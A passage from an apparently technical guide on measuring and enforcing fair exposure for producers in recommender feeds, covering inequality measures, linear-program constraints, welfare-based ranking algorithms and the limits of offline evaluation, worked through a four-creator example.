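A platform can correct clicks for position by dividing them by the item's estimated exposure. This works only if the exposure model is right. Suppose an eye-catching item has an 80% chance of being seen, but the model estimates 40%. The item's estimated relevance will then be twice what it should be, and the platform may conclude that the item deserves more exposure. Heuss and colleagues warn of this bias.

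Public research datasets have a similar flaw. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that researchers usually treat an item as irrelevant to a user who never rated it. On such data, producers whom few people have seen appear to deserve little exposure, so a merit-based measure will rate low exposure for them as fair.

### Measures of inequality

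Suppose *n* producers have exposures *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, in order from lowest to highest. Let *T* be their total and *p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ/*T* each producer's share. The Gini coefficient is

G = Σ (2*j* − *n* − 1) *x*ⱼ / (*nT*)

With four producers, the weights (2*j* − *n* − 1) are −3, −1, 1 and 3. When A has all hundred impressions, G = (3 × 100)/(4 × 100) = 0.75. If every producer is guaranteed at least ten impressions, the exposures are 10, 10, 10 and 70, and G = (−30 − 10 + 10 + 210)/400 = 0.45. G is about 0.26 when exposure is proportional to merit and 0 when exposure is equal.

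*Entropy* measures how unpredictable it is whose item a random impression will show:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Dividing the entropy of the exposure shares by log *n*, where *n* is the number of producers, puts it on a scale from 0, when one producer has all the exposure, to 1, when all shares are equal. Producers with no exposure add zero to the sum. Computing log 0 for them instead causes an error, as happened with the original formula for every recommender that Rampisela and colleagues tested.

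*Jain's index* comes from research on computer networks:

J = *T*² / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ²)

Jain's index is 0.6 if 60% of producers have equal exposure and the rest have none. Because it squares each producer's exposure, it depends heavily on the largest ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use for market concentration, is Σ *p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is producer *i*'s share of total exposure. For a fixed number of producers, the two indices rank feeds by evenness in the same order.

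The table applies these measures and two others to the feeds from the previous section. *Coverage* is the share of producers with any exposure, and the last column is the number of impressions that would have to move to make exposure proportional to merit. Exposure is more equal when the Gini coefficient is lower and when entropy and Jain's index are higher.

| Feed (A, B, C, D) | Gini | Entropy | Jain | Coverage | Impressions to move |
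|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement (100, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 60 |
| Floor of 10 (70, 10, 10, 10) | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 100% | 30 |
| Language parity (50, 0, 50, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 39 |
| Proportional to merit (40, 30, 20, 9) | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 100% | 0 |
| Equal (25, 25, 25, 25) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20 |

The measures rank the floor and language-parity feeds differently. The floor feed is more equal by the Gini coefficient and entropy, but the language-parity feed is slightly more equal by Jain's index because its largest share is 50%, compared with 70% in the floor feed. Both rankings are valid, and the choice of feed depends on whether someone worries more about creators with no audience, which favors the floor feed, or about one creator dominating, which favors the language-parity feed.

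### Measures of who is left out

Some measures look only at the producers with the least exposure. Coverage is the simplest, but it ignores how much exposure each producer gets. A feed that gives producer A 97 impressions and the others one each has full coverage, but its Gini coefficient is 0.72, only slightly better than if it showed nobody but A.

*Long-tail share* is the part of all exposure that goes to less popular producers:

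Tail share = Σ *x*ᵢ over producers in the tail / *T*

If B, C and D make up the tail, tail share is 0% under engagement ranking and 30% under the floor. Ekstrand and colleagues treat work on long-tail recommendation as a type of fairness research, on the grounds that a system should not inordinately favour creators who are already well known. The platform has to define the tail, and it should fix the list of tail producers before it changes the ranking. Otherwise a creator who becomes popular leaves the tail, and tail share can fall because that creator succeeded. Tail share also does not measure equality within the tail, since all 30 impressions could go to B.

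*Minimum exposure* is *x*₁, the exposure of the worst-off producer. On a large platform this will almost always be zero, because at least one producer will have posted nothing that users want. The exposure of the producer at a low percentile, such as the 10th, is more informative.

A *threshold count* is the share of producers who get at least some amount *m*:

Share passing = (number of producers with *x*ᵢ ≥ *m*) / *n*

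One version, which Rampisela and colleagues call the fraction of satisfied items, sets *m* to an equal share of the available places, rounded down. In the four-creator feed, *m* is 25 impressions. With the floor of ten, only A reaches 25, so the feed scores 25%, the same as if it showed A to everyone. If there are fewer places than items, *m* rounds down to zero and every item passes, whatever the system recommends.

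Yang, Xu and Ai (2023), in *Vertical Allocation-based Fair Exposure Amortizing in Ranking*, use a threshold that depends on merit. They reserve a fraction α of all exposure and divide it in proportion to relevance, so that each item has its own minimum:

Quota(*i*) = α × *T* × Relevance(*i*) / (total relevance)

If α is one half, the quotas in the four-creator feed are about 20, 15, 10 and 5 impressions. With the floor of ten, B would fall short of its quota but D would not.

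### Distance from a target

When a standard gives each producer a target share *t*ᵢ, the platform can measure the difference between the shares it planned and the shares producers got. Biega and colleagues' measure of unfairness, as *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (2023) describes it, adds up the absolute differences between accumulated attention and accumulated relevance. With both expressed as shares, this is

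Gap = Σ |*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|

Half the gap is easy to explain because it is the fraction of exposure that the platform would have to move to meet the target. Heuss and colleagues instead use the sum of squared differences, which counts one large error more heavily than several small ones that add up to the same total.

Yang and colleagues chose *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ)/2, then

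JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *t*ᵢ log₂(*t*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

JSD is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no producer in common. Yang and colleagues report 1 − JSD as a fairness score, so that it runs from 0 to 1 like their measure of ranking quality. This score can make a feed look fairer than it is. With merit-proportional targets, showing A to everyone scores 0.61, even though 60 of the hundred impressions go to the wrong producer. The floor feed, with 30 misallocated impressions, scores 0.92.

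### The generalised entropy index

Li and colleagues argue that a single inequality score conceals two things. One is whether the result depends on how heavily the measure weighs the top or the bottom of the distribution. The other is whether the inequality lies between groups of producers or within them. To examine both, they use the *generalised entropy index*, a family of measures from welfare economics. If *s*ᵢ is a producer's exposure divided by the average exposure, then

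GEI(α) = Σ (*s*ᵢ^α − 1) / (*n*α(α − 1))

The value is 0 when exposure is equal and rises with inequality. The parameter α (unrelated to the one in Yang and colleagues' quota) sets the emphasis. Low values give most weight to producers with little exposure, and high values to those with a great deal. The formula divides by zero when α is 0 or 1, so these cases use its limits:

GEI(1) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ

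GEI(0) = (1/*n*) Σ ln(1/*s*ᵢ)

For a fixed number of producers, GEI(1) ranks feeds in the same order as entropy, and GEI(2) in the same order as Jain's index. The family therefore reproduces the disagreement in the four-creator feed:

| Emphasis | Floor of 10 | Language parity |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (least exposed) | 0.43 | infinite |
| α = 1 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| α = 2 (most exposed) | 0.54 | 0.50 |

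Each value of α has its own scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

The index also divides exactly into two parts. The *between-group* part is the inequality that would remain if every producer had their group's average exposure, and the *within-group* part is the rest. For example, under the floor of ten, one language group (A and B) averages 40 impressions and the other (C and D) averages 10. With α = 2, the index is 0.54, of which 0.18 is between the groups and 0.36 is within them. Under language parity, the index is 0.50, all of it within the groups.

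Li and colleagues applied the index to eight fairness methods on three datasets, covering computer games, video-game products and beer. They tuned each method to keep about 90% of the accuracy of the recommender it modified. Some methods scored higher than others whatever the index emphasised, but the order of many pairs depended on the emphasis. On the beer data, with one of the two underlying recommenders, FairRec was best for the least exposed breweries and ElasticRank was best at limiting concentration at the top. FairRec did better than ElasticRank on the Gini coefficient but worse on entropy.

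Conventional measures can also improve while the worst-off producers lose exposure. FOCF reduced one recommender's Gini coefficient on the video-game products from 0.918 to 0.894 but raised its GEI(0) from 9.5 to 13.2.

Li and colleagues divided inequality in exposure into inequality within and between groups of producers. Most of it was usually within groups when they grouped producers by catalogue size, but much more was between groups when they used how often users had interacted with the producers' items, especially for computer games. This division describes the pattern of exposure but does not identify its cause.

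GEI(0) becomes infinite if even one producer has no exposure. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to every producer's exposure, but the result then depends on the constant. In one test on the computer-game data, the unmodified recommender gave no exposure to 23 of 42 publishers. FOCF gave some exposure to every publisher, and another method, PMMF, gave none to two. FOCF looked fairer with a constant of 10⁻¹² times the average exposure, but PMMF looked fairer with 10⁻⁹ times the average. Reporting the number of producers with no exposure is more informative here than either GEI(0) value.

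Most of the reversals were stable. Li and colleagues repeated the computer-game experiment five times, and 11 of the 12 reversals they examined reappeared in at least four runs, while the other reappeared in only one.

### How the measures compare in practice

In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) wrote several measures of group fairness in a common notation and compared them on search and recommendation data, because there was little guidance on which to use. In a 2022 study of the same subject, they found that zeros sometimes made a measure impossible to compute. According to Rampisela and colleagues, the 2022 study also found that several measures were highly correlated and insensitive to changes in the data.

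Rampisela and colleagues compared eight measures of how fairly recommenders treat individual items, using seven recommenders and six datasets. The measures mostly ranked the recommenders similarly by fairness, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 1 on a film dataset. However, seven recommenders are a small sample, and none of the correlations remained statistically significant under the two strictest corrections for multiple testing. Li and colleagues found more disagreement between measures, probably because they compared methods that redistribute exposure in different ways, whereas Rampisela and colleagues compared ordinary recommenders, some of which concentrate exposure far more than others.

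Even when the measures ranked the recommenders in the same order, their scores were far apart. One recommender on a music dataset scored 0.13 on Jain's index, 0.23 on the threshold count, 0.68 on coverage and 0.76 on entropy. All four scales run from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair), so the same recommendations could look very unfair or reasonably fair, depending on the measure.

In a simulation, Rampisela and colleagues gave 1,000 users the same ten items out of 10,000, then replaced each user's items one by one with items that nobody else had. Once they had replaced nine of the ten, coverage, entropy and the threshold count had all reached about 0.9, but Jain's index was still close to 0 because one item remained in everyone's list.

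None of the eight measures can reliably reach both ends of its scale. If each user sees *k* different items out of *n*, the Gini coefficient is highest when everyone sees the same *k* items, and even then it is only 1 − *k*/*n*. This is why the coefficient for the four-creator feed cannot exceed 0.75. A shop that recommends ten of its twenty products to each customer cannot score above 0.5, even if every customer sees the same ten.

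The lower end can be out of reach too. If 100 viewers each see one video and there are 1,000 creators, at least 900 creators get nothing and the Gini coefficient cannot fall below 0.90. Rampisela and colleagues correct for both limits by rescaling:

Corrected G = (G − lowest possible G) / (highest possible G − lowest possible G)

For the floor of ten, this gives 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. Rescaling does not change the order of recommenders on the same dataset, so Rampisela and colleagues accept the original measures for comparing systems but recommend the corrected ones for judging how fair a single system is.

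They advise against two measures that compare each item's exposure with what it would get at random. Both gave values below 0.001 for every recommender on the music and film datasets, which looks like near-perfect fairness. One of them gave the same value to all seven recommenders on a dataset, because its formula yields a constant when each user gets only one list.

None of the eight measures accounts for relevance. The equal-exposure version of the four-creator feed produces 1,950 seconds of watch time if the platform matches videos to viewers as well as it can. If it matches them as badly as possible, showing C's cooking video only to comedy fans, the total falls to 1,300. The Gini coefficient is 0 in both cases, even though C's watch time drops from 450 seconds to 250.

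Reporting fairness and relevance separately is safer than combining them in one number. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, scored five recommendations at a time, starting with positions 1 to 5 and moving down to positions 5 to 9. As they expected, relevance fell and fairness improved. The separate scores changed by up to a hundred times as much as the combined ones, so the combined scores hid most of the change. Several combined scores were also so small that they implied extreme fairness even when both separate scores were poor.

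### Matching the measure to the standard

A measure of equality is the wrong test for a platform that has chosen another standard. The merit-proportional feed has a Gini coefficient of 0.26, but reducing it to zero would misallocate 20 of the hundred impressions by that platform's own standard. A platform that guarantees a minimum level of exposure has no reason to object to inequality above that minimum.

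Measuring exposure against a floor requires both the number of creators below the floor and their total shortfall. With a floor of ten impressions, a feed with exposures of 73, 9, 9 and 9 and one with exposures of 100, 0, 0 and 0 both leave three creators below the floor, but the total shortfall is 3 impressions in the first feed and 30 in the second.

If the standard concerns impact, the platform can apply the same formulas to watch time, sales or relevant views instead of impressions. The table lists a suitable measure for each standard and the main thing each measure leaves out.

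| Standard | Suitable measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | Gini coefficient, corrected for its limits | Whether suitable viewers saw the items |
| Exposure proportional to merit | Half the gap between exposure shares and merit shares | Errors in the estimate of merit |
| Exposure floor | Share of producers who reach the floor, and total shortfall | How exposure is divided above the floor |
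| Parity between groups | Ratio of the groups' average exposures | Inequality within groups, which the generalised entropy index can add |
| Max-min | Lowest benefit, or a low percentile | Everyone better off than that |

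## Writing an exposure constraint and building a feed that meets it

After choosing an exposure target and a way to measure it, a platform has to find the feed that meets the target with the smallest loss of engagement. Singh and Joachims showed that many fairness standards can be written as constraints in a *linear program*, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly and efficiently.

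### The feed as a linear program

Take a feed that shows each user one video. Let *x*ᵤᵢ be the probability that user *u* sees item *i*, and *w*ᵤᵢ the watch time the platform predicts if that happens. With an exposure floor of *m* impressions per item, the platform chooses the probabilities that maximise expected watch time,

Σ *w*ᵤᵢ *x*ᵤᵢ (over all users and items)

subject to three conditions:

Σ *x*ᵤᵢ = 1 over all items, for each user
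Σ *x*ᵤᵢ ≥ *m* over all users, for each item
*x*ᵤᵢ ≥ 0

Under the first condition, every user sees exactly one video. The second sets the floor on expected impressions, which for each item are the sum of its probabilities across users. Without the floor, the solution shows each user the video with the highest prediction.

In the four-creator feed with a floor of ten, the solution gives these impressions:

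| Viewers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 comedy viewers | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 cooking viewers | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Every impression for B, C or D replaces one of A's, and the loss depends on who sees it. Showing B loses 6 seconds with a comedy viewer and 8 with a cooking viewer. Showing C loses 20 seconds with a comedy viewer and 2 with a cooking viewer, and showing D loses 24 with a comedy viewer and 14 with a cooking viewer. The solution shows each creator to the viewers with whom the loss is smaller, so meeting the floor loses 10 × 6 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 14 = 220 seconds, or 8.5% of the maximum.

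For ranked lists, Singh and Joachims use a matrix **P** whose entry *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that item *i* appears in position *j*. Each row and each column adds up to 1, since every item has one position and every position holds one item. They write fairness constraints in the form

**f**ᵀ**Pg** = *h*

The vector **g** lists the attention each position receives, and **f** gives each item a weight that depends on its group or relevance. To require demographic parity in the job example, the platform sets **f** to 1/3 for each man and −1/3 for each woman, and *h* to 0. This constrains the men's average exposure to equal the women's. Dividing each weight by its group's average relevance turns this into the merit-proportional constraint.

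A platform that wants yes-or-no placements instead of probabilities has to solve an *integer program*, which can take much longer. Singh and Joachims note that Biega and colleagues produce their amortised rankings this way.

### Drawing actual rankings

The solution gives probabilities, which the platform must turn into a specific feed for each user. In the example, a cooking viewer should see A with probability 1/2 and C and D with probability 1/4 each. If the platform draws a video independently for each of the forty cooking viewers, D gets ten impressions on average but fewer than ten about 44% of the time. The platform can meet the floor exactly by picking ten cooking viewers at random to see D and another ten to see C.

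Ranked lists need more care. Drawing each position separately could put the same item in two places, so the platform has to draw whole rankings. Suppose the solution for three videos is:

| Video | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The order ABC uses entries of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The smallest is 0.5, so the platform gives this ranking a probability of 0.5 and subtracts 0.5 from all three entries. Repeating the step gives BAC a probability of 0.3 and ACB a probability of 0.2, which reduces every entry to 0. This procedure, called the *Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition*, works for every matrix whose rows and columns each add up to 1. For *N* items, it needs at most (*N* − 1)² + 1 rankings. The demographic-parity solution in the job example needs only two.

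Singh and Joachims suggest basing the draw on a code computed from the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

### What one more impression costs

Solving a linear program also produces a *multiplier* for each constraint, which is the amount the objective falls if the constraint becomes stricter by one unit. Here, that is the engagement lost by guaranteeing a creator one more impression. With a floor of ten, the multipliers are 2 seconds for C, 6 for B and 14 for D. A's is zero because A already has 70 impressions.

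Multipliers rise as a higher floor uses up the placements that lose the least viewing time. Raising everyone's floor by one impression reduces viewing time by 22 seconds until the floor reaches 20. C and D then fill all forty places with cooking viewers, so D must also be shown to comedy viewers, and each further step loses 42 seconds. Equal exposure reduces viewing time by 20 × 22 + 5 × 42 = 650 seconds in total.

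A platform can also build the feed by adding each producer's multiplier to the predicted watch time. A cooking viewer's scores are then 20 for A, 18 + 2 = 20 for C and 6 + 14 = 20 for D. Because the scores tie, the feed is already the best one for these multipliers. The platform can rank each user's feed separately, and it can store one number per producer instead of a probability for every user-item pair.

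However, it still has to break the ties in the right proportions. With a bonus of 13 seconds, D gets no impressions, and with 15, D gets all forty cooking viewers. In a real feed, predictions vary from user to user, so exposure changes more gradually as the bonus increases.

### Hard constraints and penalties

The floor above is a *hard constraint*, which the feed must satisfy however much watch time is lost. A *penalty* lets the feed miss the target but reduces the objective when it does. Suppose the platform subtracts 10 seconds from the objective for each impression by which a creator falls short of ten. B and C still reach the floor, because each of their impressions reduces watch time by less than 10 seconds. D gets no impressions, because each would reduce it by 14 seconds. The total loss of watch time drops from 220 seconds to 80. Any penalty above 14 seconds per impression produces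 the same feed as the hard floor.

A platform should use a hard constraint if its priority is keeping a promise to creators, and a penalty if it will give up only so much engagement for each extra impression they receive. A hard constraint can be impossible to satisfy, while a problem with penalties still has a solution. For example, a feed with 100 impressions can't give four creators 30 each.

*Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation* (2022) uses the penalty form to re-rank each user's list. Its weight ranges from 1, which leaves the list as the recommender produced it, to 0, where only the exposure target counts.

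*Multi-channel Integrated Recommendation with Exposure Constraints* (2023) sets a hard minimum and maximum on the exposure each content channel gets. The minimum supports new channels, and the maximum stops any one channel from crowding out the variety that users want.

The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) combines the two forms to set the exposure of exploratory recommendations. It sets hard limits on total conversion revenue and on the number of exploratory items, and subtracts a penalty of (λ/2) Σ *x*ᵢ², where *x*ᵢ is item *i*'s probability of exposure. The penalty is λ/2 for showing one item with certainty and λ/8 for showing four items with probability 1/4 each. Because the penalty grows smoothly, exposure shifts gradually instead of jumping from none to all.

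### Constraints on each ranking or on the whole audience

Some methods apply the constraint to each user's ranking separately. This is much easier to compute, since one user's feed no longer depends on anyone else's, but it can lose a lot of engagement. Suppose every viewer in the four-creator feed has a 70% chance of seeing A and a 10% chance of seeing each of the others. The creators still get 70, 10, 10 and 10 impressions, but comedy viewers now average 25 seconds and cooking viewers 17.6, for a total of 60 × 25 + 40 × 17.6 = 2,204 seconds. The loss is 396 seconds (15.2%) instead of 220. Most of the extra loss comes from showing C's cooking video to comedy viewers.

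Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) that the waste can be far larger. They consider *d* + 1 users and *d* + 1 items, with one recommendation per user. Each user has a different favourite, worth 1, and values every other item at 1/*d*. If everyone sees their favourite, every item gets one impression, so exposure is equal and no value is lost. If equality must hold within each user's ranking, each user sees every item with equal probability, and average value falls to 2/(*d* + 1). With ten users and ten items, that is 0.2 instead of 1. Making exposure proportional to each user's own valuations loses less, but still nearly half the value when *d* is large.

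Do and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint on every ranking may make sense in some contexts. Hiring is plausibly one, because showing only men to one employer and only women to another would be unfair even if both groups got equal exposure overall. Creators on a feed mostly care about their total audience, so the platform should normally apply the constraint to total exposure across all users.

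### Who bears the cost

The feed that meets the floor of ten with the smallest total loss spreads that loss unevenly among viewers. Cooking viewers lose 160 of their 800 seconds, or 20%, while comedy viewers lose 60 of 1,800, or 3.3%. The program sends C and D to cooking viewers because those viewers are less attached to A.

*TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tries to share the loss more evenly. It counts a result as fair to users when everyone's list keeps the same proportion of its original quality. In the four-creator feed, the platform could equalise the losses by moving just over five of D's ten impressions to comedy viewers. Both groups would then lose about 10.5% of their watch time, but the total loss would rise from 220 seconds to about 274.

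TFROM also handles providers with several items. It aims to give each provider exposure in proportion to either the number of items it offers or their total predicted quality. Wu and colleagues compare this task to the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution, so they use heuristics. One version prepares all customers' lists at once, as for an email campaign, and another builds each customer's list when they arrive. In tests on three datasets, TFROM was fairer to both customers and providers than the methods it was compared with, and its recommendations were more personalized.

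*User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) describes earlier work on another consequence of some users losing more than others. If flexible users receive most of the less popular items, people have a reason to hide their flexibility. A cooking viewer who swiped away from everything except A would see less of D.

### Algorithms for larger feeds

Real feeds are too large for the full linear program. Do and colleagues calculate that a direct formulation needs one variable for every combination of user, item and position. Their smaller music dataset, with about 1,900 users and 2,500 artists, would need nearly 12 billion variables. Researchers have therefore developed faster methods, which offer different guarantees.

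FairRec, which *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) presents in full, treats recommendations as goods to distribute and guarantees producers a minimum amount of exposure, no higher than an equal share. Users take turns receiving the most relevant item that still has guaranteed places left, and the algorithm then fills the remaining places. The resulting lists are nearly envy-free, meaning that no user would prefer another user's list once one item is removed from it.

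Turn-taking is fast but does not minimise the loss. In the four-creator feed with a floor of ten, the loss is 240 seconds if cooking viewers choose first, close to the minimum of 220. If comedy viewers choose first, they use up the guaranteed places for C and D, and the loss rises to 500 seconds.

**Concave welfare.** Do and colleagues drop the fixed floor and maximise a sum in which each extra unit of benefit counts for less the more a user or producer already has. In an example from an article on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, one more view matters more to a producer with ten views than to one with 10 million.

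Suppose the platform adds 100 × ln(exposure) for each creator to total watch time and picks the feed with the highest sum. One more impression then adds the equivalent of about 17 seconds of watch time for a creator who has six, but only about 2 for one who has 55. The resulting feed gives A, B, C and D about 55, 13, 26 and 6 impressions and loses 214 seconds of watch time, nearly the same loss as with the floor of ten. Compared with that floor, it gives C much more exposure, because showing C loses little watch time, and gives D less.

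Do and colleagues compare such feeds using *generalised Lorenz curves*, which add up exposure starting from the least-exposed producer. The totals are 10, 20, 30 and 100 for the floor, and 6, 19, 45 and 100 for the welfare feed. The floor gives more exposure to the bottom half of producers, but the welfare feed gives more to the bottom three quarters, so neither curve is higher throughout. Do and colleagues call a feed unfair only if some other feed has curves at least as high everywhere for both users and producers, and higher somewhere for at least one of the two groups. They proved that maximising their welfare function never produces an unfair feed in this sense.

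Their algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it calculates how much one more unit of exposure would currently add for each producer, adds this bonus to the value of that producer's items for each user, and sorts each user's items by the total. It then mixes the new rankings with those from earlier rounds. Each round needs only one sort per user, and the mixture gets steadily closer to the optimum.

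Do and colleagues also constructed cases in which a strong penalty for departing from merit-proportional exposure reduces users' total benefit by almost a sixth compared with the researchers' own method, and makes exposure less equal. Someone who thinks better producers deserve more exposure may not mind the inequality, but would still have to justify the loss to users.

On the music data, Do and colleagues' method gave users more value than FairRec or the penalty methods at any Gini coefficient of 0.5 or below. When they measured inequality by the standard deviation instead, a penalty on unequal exposure did best, because it minimises the standard deviation directly.

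A platform that measures fairness with the Gini coefficient can also maximise a *Gini welfare function*, which weights producers by their exposure rank. With four producers, the weights are 7 for the least exposed, then 5, 3 and 1. The feed with the floor scores 220 and the logarithmic feed 240. But the weights change abruptly when two producers swap ranks, so this function is harder to optimise.

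**Max-min re-ranking.** A live feed has to answer each request without information about who will arrive next. PMMF allocates the exposure in each list as requests come in, giving priority to the worst-off providers. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that PMMF does this with a form of gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments in the direction that improves the objective.

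Li and colleagues describe two methods that borrow ideas from economics. TaxRank treats the accuracy lost on highly ranked items as a tax that funds a subsidy for underexposed ones. ElasticRank uses elasticity to express how much usefulness a platform must give up for a given improvement in fairness. Both can help a platform explain its choice, but neither a tax rate nor an elasticity by itself guarantees any producer a particular number of impressions.

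**Adapting a trained model.** Re-ranking methods usually have one fairness standard built in, and methods that train the recommender for fairness require retraining whenever the standard changes. Li, Cheng and colleagues leave the trained recommender unchanged and add a small neural network that takes the vectors for a user and an item and outputs a number to add to that item's score. They train the network to bring providers' exposure close to a chosen target, between and within groups, without harming the ranking's accuracy.

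Training of this kind requires calculating how a slight change in a score affects exposure. In an ordinary ranking, a slight change usually has no effect until two items suddenly swap places. Li, Cheng and colleagues therefore use soft sorting during training, in which neighbouring items swap partially, by an amount that depends on the difference between their scores. In tests on three public datasets, exposure became substantially fairer with negligible loss of accuracy. The network learns to approach the target on average, so a platform that has promised providers a minimum level of exposure would still need to check that each one receives it.

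### When retrieval has already dropped the tail

In the linear program, *x*ᵤᵢ is zero for every item *i* that retrieval has not supplied to viewer *u*, and even a very large multiplier cannot change that. If retrieval supplies D to only four of the hundred viewers, D can get at most four impressions, so the program has no solution with a floor of ten.

*Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) proves that equal exposure is not always possible. If each user sees *k* producers and one user's candidates include *k* + 1 who appear in nobody else's list, at least one of those *k* + 1 gets no exposure. Choosing at random from the candidates does not equalize exposure either, because producers who appear in more lists still get more of it.

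Even when a floor can be met, retrieval can increase the engagement lost in meeting it. If retrieval offers C's cooking video only to comedy viewers, each guaranteed impression reduces engagement by 20 seconds instead of 2, and the floor of ten reduces it by 400 seconds in all. Li and colleagues point out that re-ranking depends on the quality, diversity and scores of the candidates it receives. A platform should therefore check how many suitable users' candidate lists include each producer before it sets a floor, and if necessary reserve places for little-seen producers during retrieval.

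### When fairness is cheap

The *price of fairness* is the share of engagement or user benefit lost by meeting an exposure constraint. *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (2023) defines it in terms of the platform's revenue and derives an upper limit that depends on how far the revenue-maximising feed falls short of what the constraints require for items and users. Requirements that this feed already meets do not raise the limit, as with A's floor in the four-creator feed. Singh and Joachims saw the same effect in a test with news articles from two sources. The ordinary ranking was almost proportional to merit already, so requiring proportionality hardly changed its quality.

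Greenwood and colleagues studied how much the worst-off user loses when the worst-off item does as well as possible, and how that loss depends on users' tastes. They measure each user's benefit against that user's favourite item, and each item's benefit against what it would get if everyone saw it. In their model, two types of user rank the items in opposite orders. The loss is smallest when the types are equally common and grows as one type comes to dominate. With two items and equally common types, showing every user their favourite is also best for the items.

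The four-creator feed shows a similar effect. A floor of ten reduces engagement by 8.5% with the mixed audience. The loss would be 16.7% if all hundred viewers liked comedy and 12% if they all liked cooking, because the platform could no longer show each creator to the viewers who mind least.

Greenwood and colleagues therefore advise against setting item constraints separately for each sub-market. Guaranteeing each creator 10% of the impressions within each group of viewers would bring the loss back to 396 seconds.

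Exposure constraints may harm new users even when they do little harm to others. Suppose half of the established users value three items at 10, 4 and 1, and the rest value them at 1, 4 and 10. The platform knows nothing about a newcomer, so it assumes the average values of 5.5, 4 and 5.5. Showing the middle item appears to lose a newcomer only 1.5, compared with 6 for an established user, so the platform shows it to newcomers to meet the exposure constraint. But each newcomer actually has one of the two established tastes and also loses 6. Greenwood and colleagues proved that wrong estimates can take away almost all of the worst-off user's achievable benefit when there are item constraints, but at most half when there are none.

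They tested both results with a prototype that recommended 2020 computer-science preprints to researchers, predicting each researcher's interests from the text of their earlier papers. Each trial drew 200 papers and about 500 researchers. Without constraints, more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching anyone, even with as many researchers as papers. Guaranteeing the worst-off paper up to about 90% of the best achievable minimum caused a fairly small average loss to users, but the loss rose steeply beyond that. The loss was also larger among researchers with similar interests, as the theory predicts.

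The danger to newcomers did not appear when the prototype treated a tenth of the researchers as new. Those researchers' recommendations were already so poor that item constraints did not, on average, worsen the effect of wrong estimates. The theorems cover only two or three types of user who each see one item, so they show what can make users lose more or less from fairness, but not how much they would lose on a particular platform.

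### What offline tests leave out

Nearly all these figures come from *offline* tests, which apply a new ranking to stored data or predictions. Do and colleagues, for example, treat the model's estimated preferences as the truth because they want to compare ranking methods, not prediction errors. Such a test measures the loss of predicted engagement, which can differ from the real loss. If cooking viewers would actually watch C for 23 seconds instead of the predicted 18, the floor of ten would reduce watch time by 170 seconds, but the offline test would still give 220.

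Stored data also contain little about the producers whom an exposure floor promotes, because the old recommender rarely showed them. *FARE* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using KuaiRand-Pure, a short-video dataset that includes videos shown to users at random, so the old recommender did not influence who saw them. But most platforms show few videos at random.

Even random data cannot show how people's behaviour changes after the feed changes. Viewers may come to like a creator they meet repeatedly, or open the app less often, and creators may post more. The recommender then learns from the new behaviour and changes the feed again. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's bedtime reminders, which were meant to reduce late-night use, and found that ignoring the recommender's learning can be misleading. In a large field experiment, late-night engagement rose by 14.75%.

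## Keeping exposure on target as the feed changes

A feed that meets its exposure target today can miss it tomorrow, even if the platform changes nothing. In the four-creator feed with a floor of ten, each comedy viewer sees B with probability 1/6, and each cooking viewer sees C and D with probability 1/4 each. Suppose the next hundred viewers include 80 comedy viewers and 20 cooking viewers, instead of 60 and 40. The same probabilities then give B about 13 impressions but C and D only five each, half the floor.

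New items cause a similar problem, because the old solution doesn't include them. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, using records from the games platform Steam. They trained recommenders on the earlier half of the records, then released new games in five stages and updated the recommenders at each stage. By the fifth stage, games released during the test made up 51% of what users chose. Two standard recommenders almost never recommended them, and a third, which also used descriptions of the games, recommended far fewer than users wanted. The feedback loop then left each update with too little evidence about the newer games.

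Videos also lose their appeal quickly. *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured play progress, the fraction of a video that people watch, in two Kuaishou datasets, one from 2020 and one from 2022. Play progress peaked within a week for 92.9% of the videos in the 2020 data and 94.5% in the 2022 data, then held stable before declining steeply. Among popular videos, it was 43% lower in the decline phase than in the growth phase in the 2020 data, and 16% lower in the 2022 data. Some of this drop may come from a change of audience, if the recommender shows older videos to people with less interest in them. But a platform that makes up a video's missing impressions a month late will probably reach viewers who care less about it, and by then the creator may have quit.

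### Adding a bonus for producers who fall behind

A platform can correct the feed as it runs, using a *feedback controller*. Like a thermostat, a controller compares a measurement with a target and responds to the difference. The simplest version changes each item's score:

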